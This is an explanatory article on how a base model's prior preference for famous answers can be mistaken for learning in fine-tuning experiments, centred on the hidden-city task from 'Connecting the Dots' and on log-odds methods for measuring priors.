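# Prior-knowledge confounds in fine-tuning experiments: telling what a model learned from what it already favoured

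## How a model's prior can pass for learning

A prior-knowledge confound in a language-model experiment is the error of crediting training for answers the model already favoured. Researchers train an existing model further on a small set of examples, question it, and attribute its right answers to that training. But the model may have favoured some of those answers beforehand, and the score alone does not show how much of the result is due to the new training.

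### Two stages of training

Developers first pretrain a language model on text, using an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal weights so that it predicts the text better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, puts the scale of pretraining at billions or trillions of examples. Developers later fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. The survey mentions a general-purpose model that developers train further on radiological images.

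The survey uses "base model" only for a model fresh from pretraining. Fine-tuning experiments often start from a model that its developer has already taught to chat, so they need a looser definition, in which the base model is the model before the fine-tuning under study. Papers also call this the "untrained model", although it has already had nearly all of its training.

Given a question, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, so it assigns probabilities to many possible answers. When the answer is one token long, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test, experimenters can often read its probability directly. For longer answers, they usually estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answer appears. If 30 of 100 replies are "Paris", the estimate is 0.30. The prior is an answer's probability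 in the base model, before fine-tuning.

A high prior can come from repetition. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, found that models early in pretraining pick whichever of two countries the text has named more often, and that this bias later shrinks but doesn't disappear. A city's fame, meaning how often its name occurs in the pretraining text, is correlated with its population, but imperfectly. Kinshasa is one of the most populous cities in the world, yet Paris almost certainly appears far more often in English text.

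Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the City Through the Lens of Language Models*, gave ten models anonymous statistical profiles of real urban centres and had them rate how typical each was of what people mean by a city. The highest-rated profiles had a median population of about half a million, against roughly 110,000 for urban centres in general. Because the models rated typicality rather than guessing names, the results bear on the Paris question only indirectly, but they suggest that when a city is unnamed, the default is a big one. The problem also arises outside geography. In the experiments of *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025), base models already gave substantial probability to the target answers before fine-tuning.

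### City 50337

The confound matters most in research on out-of-context reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, uses the term for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that requires real reasoning, but none of that reasoning appears in its context. For example, a model might have to name the person who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, without writing any intermediate steps. To answer correctly (Camilo José Cela, who won in 1989), it has to combine two facts.

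In fine-tuning experiments, the facts come from the training data. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea to Berglund and colleagues, who in 2023 fine-tuned a model on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that speaks German. The model replied in German when prompted as Pangolin.

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model on clues to a fact that the training data never stated. They replaced a real city's name with an uninformative label, such as "City 50337", and trained the model on the city's distances and directions from known cities (16,900 km from Sydney, for instance). When they then asked the model what City 50337 was, with no distances in the prompt, it could correctly answer "Paris".

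This result is impressive if the model worked out Paris from the distances, but a model that has learned nothing and has to name some city is also likely to say Paris. Treutlein and colleagues note that a model might be inclined to say Paris because it is popular and well known. To allow for this, they compared its scores with baselines, meaning how often the fine-tuned model gives the same answer when asked about randomly chosen code names. In most experiments, one could look at the model's working to tell whether it guessed or inferred the answer, but out-of-context reasoning by definition produces no visible working.

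Evans acknowledges the related problem that researchers often do not know for sure whether a model reasoned or merely memorised a response. He suggests choosing questions whose answers are very unlikely to have been memorised. This works well enough for questions about Taylor Swift and the Nobel Prize. It does not help with City 50337, because the model could not have memorised what that label stands for during pretraining. The model can still be right by luck, at a rate that depends on how strongly it favours Paris.

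*Connecting the Dots* formally defines a setup in which a hidden fact generates both the training documents and the test questions, and a model can do well on the questions only by learning that fact from the documents. A model with a strong prior towards the correct answers violates this condition, because it can do well without learning from the documents. The prior-knowledge confound occurs when an experimenter assumes the condition still holds and attributes an effect of the base model's prior to fine-tuning.

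The prior-knowledge confound resembles two better-known problems, leakage and overfitting. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes leakage, in which a benchmark's test questions enter the training data and the score comes to reflect recall. The prior-knowledge confound can occur without any leakage. In ordinary overfitting, a model fits the particular wording of its training examples and does badly on anything else, whereas a model with a strong prior may do well on new questions without having learned anything from the examples.

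The confound can push a score either way. When the true answer is famous, the prior inflates the score, and the experimenter credits the training with answers that the base model would have given anyway. When the true answer has a more famous rival, the prior lowers the score. Treutlein and colleagues saw this with Ankara, which their fine-tuned models mistook for Istanbul. Judging by accuracy alone, an experimenter would conclude that such training had failed, though it may have made the true answer much more likely, just not as likely as the rival. Avoiding both errors at once is hard, because replacing an obscure city with a famous one removes the rival but lets the model guess the right answer without having learned it.

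### Counting in log-odds

Measuring how much of an answer came from training requires a scale on which the prior and the training add up. Percentage points are a poor choice, as an example from Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, shows. The odds of an answer with probability p are p/(1−p), so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 1 and double five times, which raises the probability from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. Each doubling represents equally strong evidence, but the first adds 17 points and the last adds 3.

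Taking the logarithm of the odds repairs this. Every doubling now adds the same amount, about 0.69 in natural logarithms, wherever it starts. A probability of 0.50 has log-odds of zero, smaller probabilities have negative log-odds, and the scale has no end in either direction. The rule for a fine-tuning experiment is then:

**log-odds after training = log-odds before training + contribution of training**

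In *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, Good (2003) defines the weight of evidence as the logarithm of the ratio of the odds after the evidence to the odds before it. Good recalls that Alan Turing, who used the same quantity against the German naval Enigma cipher, called its unit a "natural ban" when the logarithms were natural.

Suppose an experiment with two hidden cities, Paris and a small town, gives the results below. The figures are invented, although 0.56 echoes the average share of correct city names that Treutlein and colleagues reported across their five cities.

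| Invented example | Probability before | Probability after | Gain in points | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Contribution of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.30 | 0.56 | 26 | −0.85 | 0.24 | 1.1 |
| Small town | 0.001 | 0.10 | 10 | −6.91 | −2.20 | 4.7 |

Training had a far larger effect on the small town than on Paris, even though Paris has the higher score and gained more percentage points. It multiplied the odds of Paris by about 3, from 0.43 to 1.27, and the odds of the small town by 111, from 1 in 999 to 1 in 9. If training had added only 1.1 to the small town's log-odds, as it did for Paris, the town's probability would have risen from 0.1% to 0.3%, and most experimenters would have reported no effect. Adding 4.7 to the log-odds of Paris would have raised its probability to 98%.

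The same calculation works when the true city has a famous rival, if we compare just those two answers instead of comparing one answer with all the rest. Suppose the base model favours the rival over the true city by 100 to 1 (another invented figure), so the log-odds of the true city against the rival are −4.6. Training on the clues multiplies the odds in favour of the true city by 20, which adds 3.0 to the log-odds. They are now −1.6, so the model still favours the rival by 5 to 1. If it always gives its most likely answer, it names the wrong city every time, even though training contributed nearly three times as much as it did for Paris.

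Log-odds measure the effect of training rather than how good the model has become. The trained model still gets the small town in the table wrong nine times in ten, and someone who wants to use the model may reasonably care only about that. The scale is also very sensitive near zero. If the town's prior were 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the contribution of training would be 7.0 instead of 4.7, but an experimenter who asked the base model the question 100 times would most likely see no correct answer in either case.

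### What the rule assumes

The rule holds for any model, however erratic, because the contribution of training is defined as the difference between two measurements. It resembles Bayes' theorem, in which prior log-odds plus the weight of the evidence give the posterior log-odds, but it does not assume that models weigh evidence as the theorem prescribes.

The closest precedent is *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* by Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023). They write the log-probability that a fine-tuned model gives to an answer as the sum of the base model's log-probability and a "behavior delta", the change from fine-tuning. They note that this works for any fine-tuned model. Subtracting one answer's equation from another's gives the log-odds rule for that pair. For example, fine-tuning changes the log-odds of Paris over Lyon by the delta for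 Paris minus the delta for Lyon.

The evidence is mixed on whether models actually update in a Bayesian way. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used the same sum of prior log-odds and evidence to predict how a model's answers shift as the number of examples in its prompt grows. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) presents evidence that larger and more capable pretrained models update more consistently with the theorem. However, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in a prompt, though they do much better when they can reason at length and run code. All three studies concern evidence in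 the prompt, and none shows how fine-tuning combines with a prior.

This matters when predicting a result, not just describing one. Subtraction gives training's contribution to the small town, 4.7. But predicting that the same kind of clues would also add 4.7 to Paris, and raise it to 98%, relies on an assumption about how models learn that could be wrong.

The contribution of training also includes its side effects. A chat model may refuse to name City 50337 before fine-tuning because the label is new to it, then name cities freely afterwards because the fine-tuning data use such labels for ordinary places. Its probability of answering "Paris" would then rise even if every distance in the data were wrong. Subtracting the prior removes what the base model already favoured, but measuring how much of the remainder comes from the clues requires a second model, trained on data of the same form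 without the clues.

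## The hidden-city experiment and the case of Ankara

The experiment with City 50337 is one of five tasks in *Connecting the Dots*. What a model could have learned from it depends on the number of clues and how noisy they were.

### The training data

Treutlein and colleagues hid the identities of five cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each got a code name made of the word "City" and a random five-digit number. They changed the numbers between fine-tuning runs so that the results would not depend on the quirks of one label.

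Every training example and test question began with the same system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's message. It described a GPS company that gives each city a unique ID, and said that the model was the company's assistant and had access to the cities' real names. Because the prompt establishes that City 50337 is a real city, the model only has to work out which one. The prompt also encourages the model to guess, since an assistant with access to the names would be expected to know the answer.

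Each training question was about either the distance or the compass direction between a hidden city and a known one. In one published example, the distance from Santiago to City 50337, which stands for Paris, is 11,800 km (the actual distance is about 11,650 km). In another, City 50337 lies north of Kinshasa.

For each hidden city, the researchers picked 500 known cities at least 2,000 km away, because a model might have located the hidden city from one or two closer ones. To pick each known city, they drew a country at random and took its most populous unused city, since drawing directly from a list of cities would have favoured countries with many entries.

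Then they added a random error of up to 200 km either way to the distances, converted about half of the results to miles, and rounded to the nearest hundred. They did this to stop the model from matching the figures to distances it had memorised in pretraining.

Each hidden city had 5,000 examples, one for each combination of five phrasings, two kinds of question and 500 known cities. Another 45 examples per hidden city compared it with itself and the other hidden cities, bringing the total for all five to 25,225. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 ten times and GPT-4, which cost more, five times.

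### What the models could answer

The first test repeated the training task with known cities that were not in the fine-tuning data. For each question, the researchers sampled 100 answers and took the median as the model's prediction. For known cities at least 2,000 km away, GPT-3.5 missed the true distance by about 283 km and GPT-4 by about 180 km. GPT-3.5 did worse on closer cities, which the researchers think was probably because it had trouble producing distances shorter than those in training. The model got all the directions right.

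The average of 56% correct names comes from the second test, in which the researchers asked GPT-3.5, "What city encodes to City 50337?" They again sampled 100 answers and excluded refusals when calculating the percentage.

The food question needs an extra step, because the model must know which country City 50337 is in and then which of five options is a common food there. Treutlein and colleagues had GPT-4 list 20 foods for each country and kept only those that GPT-3.5 could assign to the right country. When the wrong options were foods of neighbouring countries, GPT-3.5 gave the correct food an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. The fine-tuned models also beat the baselines on these questions. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on questions about the hidden cities.

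A model can answer the food question correctly without knowing the city, because boeuf bourguignon is as good an answer for Lyon as for Paris. It can also say which country City 50337 is in without knowing which city it is. Researchers can therefore detect a mix-up between two cities in the same country only by asking the model to name the city.

The researchers also tested GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning, by putting 10, 100 or 200 clues about a hidden city in its prompt. They asked it the same questions and allowed no written reasoning. It did no better than the baselines on any of the questions. GPT-4o, a newer model, did better than GPT-3.5 but worse than the fine-tuned models.

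Treutlein and colleagues take this failure as evidence that the model probably identified the city during fine-tuning. If a model cannot identify the city with the clues in front of it, it is unlikely to do so at test time by recalling the clues from training and working out the answer then. This argument counts against recall but does not rule out a lucky guess, which requires neither clues nor recall.

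### Istanbul for Ankara

Treutlein and colleagues tried Ankara as well as the five cities. According to an appendix on the choice of cities, GPT-3.5 models mistook Ankara for Istanbul even when the researchers added distances to nearby cities in Turkey, which the main design leaves out. They blame a strong bias from pretraining that kept the model from learning the right city.

Ankara is Turkey's capital and has more than five million inhabitants, but Istanbul is about three times as large and appears in far more writing. If the bias can make the experiment fail even for a capital city, an experiment that hid ordinary towns would presumably have gone worse.

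So the researchers used large, well-known cities instead. They argue that this does not make the task trivial, because the fine-tuned model can still tell apart two fairly close cities when both are populous, such as London and Paris. It has trouble telling Paris from a small city in France. They conclude that the model can use distances to find the right city as long as the pretraining bias does not interfere.

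For Ankara, the appendix does not give the number of models the researchers trained, how often the answer was Istanbul, or how probable either name was before fine-tuning. Without those figures, nobody can say how much the training contributed.

It is also unclear which Turkish cities the researchers added. Their usual procedure takes a country's most populous city first, which for Turkey is Istanbul. If they followed it here, the model was trained on examples placing the hidden city some 350 km from Istanbul and still identified it as Istanbul. The mistake is less striking if they left Istanbul out.

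The researchers settled on famous cities after a less famous one failed, so the 56% is an average over the kind of city they expected to work. It shows that GPT-3.5 could produce the right name for some hidden cities, but not how often such training would succeed for a city picked at random.

*Learning New Facts with QLoRA* (2026) makes the opposite choice. It teaches models local geography, such as which road is nearest to a landmark, and uses towns of 5,000 to 80,000 people because models may already have learned about popular cities. The two choices address different risks. When the training data name the town, the model has no reason to confuse it with a famous city, so the risk is that it could already answer the questions before fine-tuning. When the name is hidden, the model has to choose among all the cities it has learned about, and it may favour a famous one.

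### What the distances could settle

The clues may have been too noisy to separate two cities 350 km apart, or the model may have made poor use of clues that did separate them. We can check the first possibility using the published design, assuming the Ankara data had the same noise.

Mumbai is 4,461 km from Ankara and 4,812 km from Istanbul on a spherical Earth. With an error of up to 200 km either way, and ignoring rounding for now, an example about Ankara could give any distance from 4,261 to 4,661 km, and one about Istanbul any distance from 4,612 to 5,012 km. The ranges overlap only from 4,612 to 4,661 km, which is about 12% of the Ankara range. A single example giving Ankara's distance from Mumbai therefore has an 88% chance of ruling out Istanbul.

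Mumbai is nearly the best case, because it lies almost on the line through the two cities. Kinshasa lies almost at right angles to that line and is about equally far from both.

| Known city | Distance to Ankara (km) | Distance to Istanbul (km) | Difference (km) | Chance that one noisy distance leaves Istanbul possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mumbai | 4,461 | 4,812 | 351 | 12% |
| London | 2,834 | 2,499 | 335 | 16% |
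| Lagos | 4,741 | 4,603 | 138 | 65% |
| Kinshasa | 5,236 | 5,228 | 8 | 98% |

For a distant city, the difference is roughly 350 km times the cosine of θ, the angle between the direction of that city and the line through Ankara and Istanbul. The noise range is 400 km wide, so:

**chance that Istanbul remains possible = 1 − (350 × |cos θ|) / 400**

If the known cities lie evenly in all directions, |cos θ| averages 2/π, or 0.64, and Istanbul's chance of surviving each distance averages 44%. The probability that it survives all 20 independent distances is 0.44²⁰, or about 1 in 12 million.

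Rounding makes the distances less informative, especially in miles, because a distance rounded to the nearest hundred miles covers a band 161 km wide. Including rounding raises the average chance that a distance fails to rule out Istanbul from 44% to about 59%, and the chance that all 20 fail to about 1 in 35,000. Known cities also aren't spread evenly in all directions, but even if half of the 20 were as useless as Kinshasa, the chance of not ruling out Istanbul would be only about 1 in 190, and the design has 500 known cities for each hidden one.

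With all 500 distances, a statistician could do much more than choose between Ankara and Istanbul. Noise and rounding together give each distance a typical error of about 120 km, but fitting a position to all of them would normally place the hidden city within about 10 km north to south and east to west. The statistician would need to know where the known cities are and infer the size of the noise from the data, but neither is a serious obstacle.

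The direction questions add little here, because from thousands of kilometres away Ankara and Istanbul nearly always lie in the same compass direction. Nearby cities are more useful because the difference between their distances to Ankara and Istanbul can be proportionally much larger, even though it can never exceed 350 km. Kayseri, in central Turkey, is about 260 km from Ankara and 610 km from Istanbul. Mumbai has the same 350 km gap, but Istanbul is only 8% farther from Mumbai than Ankara is, while it is more than twice as far from Kayseri. A model that recalls distances only to within about 10% could therefore use Kayseri, but not Mumbai, to tell the two cities apart. If the added Turkish cities were like Kayseri, even a rough reading of the clues should have been enough to identify Ankara over Istanbul.

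### What the model took from them

The evidence was therefore sufficient to identify the city, but the model failed to infer it. GPT-3.5's failure with up to 200 clues in the prompt is consistent with this, since far fewer would have been enough.

The distance error suggests how roughly the model learned from the clues. A model that took Ankara for Istanbul but otherwise knew every distance exactly would have a median error of about 247 km, because half of all directions lie within 45 degrees of the line through the two cities, and in those directions the mistake shifts a distance by at least 247 km. This is smaller than the 283 km error that GPT-3.5 achieved on the five famous cities. At that level of precision, replacing Ankara with Istanbul would hardly show in the training task.

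GPT-4 might have distinguished the two, since its error of 180 km is below 247 km. The appendix mentions Ankara only for GPT-3.5.

The comparison is suggestive but loose, because predicting a distance requires locating both cities, and some of the 283 km must come from misplacing the known city or from faulty arithmetic. A model might correctly identify City 50337 as Paris and still be hundreds of kilometres off on the distance to Jakarta. Even with an error of this size on each distance, a statistician could still identify the hidden city, because independent errors mostly cancel across 500 cities, while a wrong guess about the hidden city distorts the distances in a regular pattern. Imprecise distances could therefore explain the Ankara result only if the errors don't cancel or if fine-tuning is bad at combining many weak clues.

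Research on models' geographical knowledge gives some support to the idea of a coarse map. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple regression that predicts a place's coordinates from the model's internal activity when it reads the name. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) tested early models such as BERT and GPT-2 and found average errors of 2,500 to 5,000 km, good enough to get the continent right. *There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024) found a much better map in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a model closer to GPT-3.5 in ability. The average error for landmarks was about 860 km (535 miles), still more than twice the distance from Ankara to Istanbul. That average excludes landmarks that the model could not place in the right country.

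Maps recovered from small recent models are no more precise. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) recovered a world map from Qwen3-1.7B that accounts for 62% of the variation in cities' latitudes and 66% in their longitudes, leaving errors about 60% as large as the spread of the cities. All these figures describe what a simple regression can read out of a model, and the model may encode more than that. They are also averages over thousands of places, most of them less written about than Istanbul.

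If the clues narrowed the answer down only to western Turkey, the prior would decide among the cities there, and it favours Istanbul. This explains the mistake without assuming that the model ignored the distances, since a model that ignored them would have had no reason to pick a Turkish city. It also fits what Treutlein and colleagues report about London and Paris, which are about 340 km apart, almost the same distance as Ankara and Istanbul. London and Paris are about equally famous, so even weak evidence can decide between them.

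That comparison is the best argument that fame is the cause, but it has a gap. Paris was among the five hidden cities and London was not, so a model that answered "Paris" for anything in that part of Europe would appear to tell the two apart. To rule this out, the researchers would have to hide London as well and show that the model answers "London", but they report no such run.

London and Paris are also in different countries, while Ankara and Istanbul are both in Turkey. Liétard and colleagues found that language models represent cities in the same country more similarly than cities in different countries. Ankara and Istanbul may therefore be hard to separate because they share a country, regardless of their fame. The trouble with Paris and small French cities doesn't show whether fame or a shared country is responsible, since those pairs also differ in fame and share a country. São Paulo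 and Rio de Janeiro would make a better test because they are about 360 km apart, in the same country, and both world-famous. If a model trained on Rio's distances answered "Rio", a shared country would not be enough to explain the Ankara case.

### On an open model

Treutlein and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so they could not look inside the models or control the details of training. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, one of the follow-ups in Evans's 2026 reading list, repeats the hidden-city task on Gemma 3 12B, a Google model whose weights anyone can download.

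In that study, Atticus Wang and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that leaves the model's own weights unchanged and trains small sets of extra weights added to them. When they added these throughout the model, it learned almost nothing about the city's identity. When they added them at a single layer (one of the stages that process the input in turn), they got what they call "non-trivial" accuracy for Tokyo, but only at layers 14 to 16. They suspect that the smaller intervention works better because it overfits less, and they got a similar effect by adding a single learned vector to the model's activity whenever the code name appeared.

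This result is weaker than the one on GPT-3.5, and it complicates the explanation based on fame. Tokyo is one of the most famous cities in the world, so the prior should have helped, yet training the whole model still failed. Whether a model identifies a hidden city evidently depends a lot on how it is trained. GPT-3.5 might have missed Ankara partly because of its training setup, and might have identified it with a different one. But a bad setup alone would more likely produce scattered guesses, and the GPT-3.5 models settled on the most famous city in the right country.

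## Measuring what the base model favours before training

The Ankara result does not show how strongly GPT-3.5 favoured Istanbul before fine-tuning. Other studies show how pretraining produces a preference for famous names, but the strength of that preference depends on the model, the question and even the wording. An experimenter therefore has to measure it on the base model before fine-tuning.

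### Where the preference comes from

When nothing in a pretraining text indicates which country comes next, the model minimises its average error by giving each name a probability equal to its share of mentions. According to Chan and colleagues, the pretraining text of OLMo 2, a family of open models, mentions China 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. A model with no other information would therefore favour China over Luxembourg by 65 to 1, or 4.2 in log-odds.

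To test whether frequency causes the preference, Chan and colleagues trained small models (163 million parameters) from scratch on text whose name counts they controlled. The main task was to say which of two countries has the larger area. Models this small don't learn the task from ordinary text, so the researchers mixed in a few synthetic sentences that state the right answer for pairs of countries. Every 200 training steps, they asked the model about pairs of countries in both orders. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict its choices from the ratio of the two countries' mentions so far, their order in the question and the ratio of their true areas. They judged the importance of each factor by how much worse the predictions became without it.

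Frequency had the most influence at first, peaking around step 200 and fading by step 1,000, whatever the share of synthetic sentences. When that share was 0.1%, the models next chose by position, picking whichever country the question mentioned first (or last), and after about 2,500 steps they began to choose by true area. With 0.01% or no synthetic sentences, they kept choosing by position, while with 1% they went straight from frequency to true area.

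Guessing that the more frequently mentioned of two countries is larger works fairly well, because the countries people write about most tend to be large. The correlation between a country's mentions and its area, both on a logarithmic scale, is 0.62. If both followed a bell curve on that scale, this guess would be right about 71% of the time.

The researchers then selected text in which every country appeared about equally often, and evened out the synthetic sentences as well. This left the most-mentioned country appearing 11 times as often as the least-mentioned one, down from 6,800 times. The frequency phase nearly disappeared, and the models learned the true comparison sooner. This is good evidence that frequency causes the preference, though the researchers acknowledge that selecting different text also changes its subject matter.

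Models trained on ordinary text, in which some names appear more often than others, had begun to learn the task by late in training, but they were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent name. A preference for frequent names can evidently persist alongside knowledge of the facts.

Chan and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, trained only on natural text. They used nine comparisons, such as the populations of US states and the release years of films, and asked for both the larger and the smaller item, making 18 variants. At the earliest available checkpoint of the largest model, name frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of the 18. These included eight of the nine variants that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong, so partial knowledge of the answers cannot explain the pattern. Nobody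 altered these models' training text, so the causal evidence comes only from the small models.

### Fame in finished models

Fully trained models can give the relevant figures and still choose between items by fame. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models which of two items was larger on attributes such as river length and city population, and also asked for the figures. The ranking implied by a model's figures was right more often than its direct choice.

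Larger cities are usually more famous, so it is hard to tell whether a model is judging by size or by fame. Lehmann and colleagues therefore built a balanced set in which the larger item was the more famous one exactly half the time, regardless of the order of the names or the accuracy of the model's figures. Models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the larger item was also the more famous one. At a ratio of 1.2, accuracy might be 66% when the larger item is more famous and 55% when it is less famous. The order of the names had a stronger effect, with a ratio of almost 2 in one small model.

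In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens of text used to pretrain two newer OLMo models. They then had the models compare pairs of these by popularity. The ranking from the larger model's judgements had a correlation of 0.795 with the ranking by mentions.

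That figure is less impressive than it looks, because for each type the researchers used only the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned entities in a larger sample. A model that could tell the two groups apart but guessed at random within each would score 0.75. Within the groups, the correlation was 0.509 for the famous entities and 0.308 for the rare ones. For places, it was 0.696 and 0.241. Mention counts can help predict that a model will favour Paris over a village, but they are little help in predicting which of two villages it will favour. Wikipedia page views, a common substitute for mention counts, don't help with obscure places either, because they had almost no correlation with mentions among the rare places.

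*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tests models on several versions of each multiple-choice question, with the same right answer but wrong options that differ in fame. It reports that models chose popular wrong answers 66% of the time in the hardest version, where every wrong option was more famous than the right one.

The 66% comes from one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, on one set of questions, and it doesn't show that fame misled the model. In the hardest version, every wrong option was more famous than the right answer, so any mistake meant choosing a more famous option. The model's accuracy on that version was 31.1%, almost the same as the 31.2% it scored when the wrong options were selected at random. Results for stronger models are better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55.4% of the questions correctly when the wrong options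 were more famous than the right answer, and 64.6% when they were less famous.

Abdallah and colleagues correct for the bias by dividing each option's probability by an estimated popularity prior. In log-odds, this means subtracting the prior, as in a fine-tuning experiment. But they estimate the prior largely from Wikipedia page views, which may be a poor guide to what a particular model favours.

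None of these four studies tested what a model says when it has to name an unidentified city. Their results make it likely that the model would name a famous city, but don't show how likely it is to say Paris rather than London or New York.

### Reading the probabilities

The most direct way to measure what the base model favours is to give it the exact test question and read the probability of each candidate answer. For an answer several tokens long, the experimenter multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it.

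Reading only the first token is quicker but can mix up answers, since "New York" and "New Delhi" both begin with "New". Chan and colleagues compared names at the first token where they differ, such as "States" and "Kingdom" for the United States and the United Kingdom. This gives the odds between two names that share a beginning, but not the probability of either.

The opposite problem is that one answer can have several names. The prior of New York is the sum of the probabilities of "New York", "New York City", "NYC" and any other form that the experimenter would accept. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give an example in which Gemma 2 9B had to name the maker of the Volvo B58, a bus. The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", had a probability of almost zero, but "Volvo", which they also accepted, had 0.012. Reading only the reference answer would have made the prior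 look far smaller than it was. (The model's favourite was BMW, at 0.76, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58.)

Chat models often begin a reply with a phrase such as "The city is", so the probability that the first token is "Paris" may be tiny even if most replies name Paris. The experimenter can supply the opening phrase and read the probabilities after it, although the model might have begun differently on its own. Most closed models don't expose token probabilities, as Abdallah and colleagues note, so the experimenter has to rely on the models' replies.

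### Why one greedy answer is not enough

Asking the base model once, with the sampling temperature set to zero, shows which answer came first, but not by how much. At that setting the model always produces its most probable next token, which is called greedy decoding. A wrong answer is therefore not enough to call the fact unknown.

Suppose the base model gives London a probability of 0.31 and Paris 0.30. Its greedy answer is always London, so the prior for Paris measured from greedy answers is zero. Fine-tuning that adds 0.04 to the log-odds of Paris against London changes every greedy answer to Paris. Accuracy rises from 0% to 100%, although the relative probabilities of the two cities have barely changed.

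Such near misses seem to be common. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) found that when models answer wrongly, they often still assign substantial probability to the correct answer.

Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable answer, because it chooses one token at a time. If "New York" has a probability of 0.20, "New Delhi" 0.15 and "Paris" 0.30, the most probable first token is "New", at 0.35. Greedy decoding then produces "New York", although "Paris" is more probable.

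### Sampling many answers

Sampling many free-form answers avoids these problems and works with any model that accepts questions, as long as the experimenter counts different names for the same city as one answer.

Answers should be sampled at a temperature of 1, because they appear in proportion to the model's own probabilities only at that setting. At 0.5, sampling squares each token's probability and rescales them to sum to 1. Two single-token answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 then appear at a ratio of 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. The lower temperature doubles the log-odds between them, which makes a weak prior look even weaker.

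The main weakness of sampling is that it reveals little about rare answers. If none of *n* samples is correct, the prior could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). This limits what an experimenter can conclude about training. In the earlier invented example, the small town had a prior of 0.001 and a probability of 0.10 after training, so training raised its log-odds by 4.7. The table shows how much of this increase an experimenter could establish if no sample from the base model named the town and the probability after training were known.

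| Samples, none correct | Highest plausible prior | Log-odds of that prior | Training contributed at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | −2.8 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 3.0% | −3.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | −5.8 | 3.6 |

A 95% chance of getting at least one correct answer would require about 3,000 samples. For answers this rare, reading the model's probabilities takes much less compute when they are available.

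Even large samples can miss facts that a model has stored. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also trained a simple classifier to judge, from a model's internal activity, whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

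A fact that the model has stored but almost never outputs has a low prior. If fine-tuning brings it out, the log-odds rule correctly attributes the change to training. But the training may only have made the stored knowledge easier to express, so the change doesn't show that the model learned the fact from the new data. This is a serious concern in experiments that teach real facts using real names, but less so in those that use code names such as City 50337.

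### When the model refuses

The result can depend heavily on how the experimenter counts refusals. Suppose the base model refuses 90 times out of 100 and says "Paris" in 3 of the other 10 replies. The prior is 0.03 if refusals count as answers and 0.30 if they don't. If the fine-tuned model never refuses and says "Paris" 56% of the time, training raised the log-odds of "Paris" by 3.7 if refusals count and by 1.1 if they don't. The larger figure includes the model's new willingness to answer, so the smaller one is a better measure of whether the model learned the city's identity.

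Treutlein and colleagues excluded refusals when they scored the fine-tuned models. Doing the same for the base model leaves fewer answers from which to estimate its preferences. If 3 out of 10 remaining answers give the response being measured, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The experimenter can collect more answers by telling the model to guess or by writing the start of its reply.

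Including part of the answer in the prompt gives too much away. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses the first token of a correct answer as a cue, to test whether a model can recall the rest. As a control, it also tries the beginnings of wrong answers of the same type and prior probability. A hidden-city experiment would need a similar control. If a model completes "Par" as "Paris" but also "Lon" as "London", the completions don't show which city it favoured.

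Another way to force a choice is to list some cities and ask the model to pick one. The result then depends on which cities are listed, because a model that would have said London can't pick it if it isn't there. It also depends on the order of the options. When Chan and colleagues asked an early checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 which of two people was born more recently, it chose the second-named person in both orders for 72.5% of the pairs. For those pairs, asking in only one order would have revealed almost nothing about what the model knew of the people.

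Asking the question in both orders and averaging the log-odds can correct for the effect of position. If a model picks Paris over Lyon 90% of the time when Paris comes first and 60% when it comes second, the log-odds are 2.2 and 0.4. Their average is 1.3, which corresponds to a probability of 79%. The effect of position cancels if being first adds as much to the log-odds as being second takes away.

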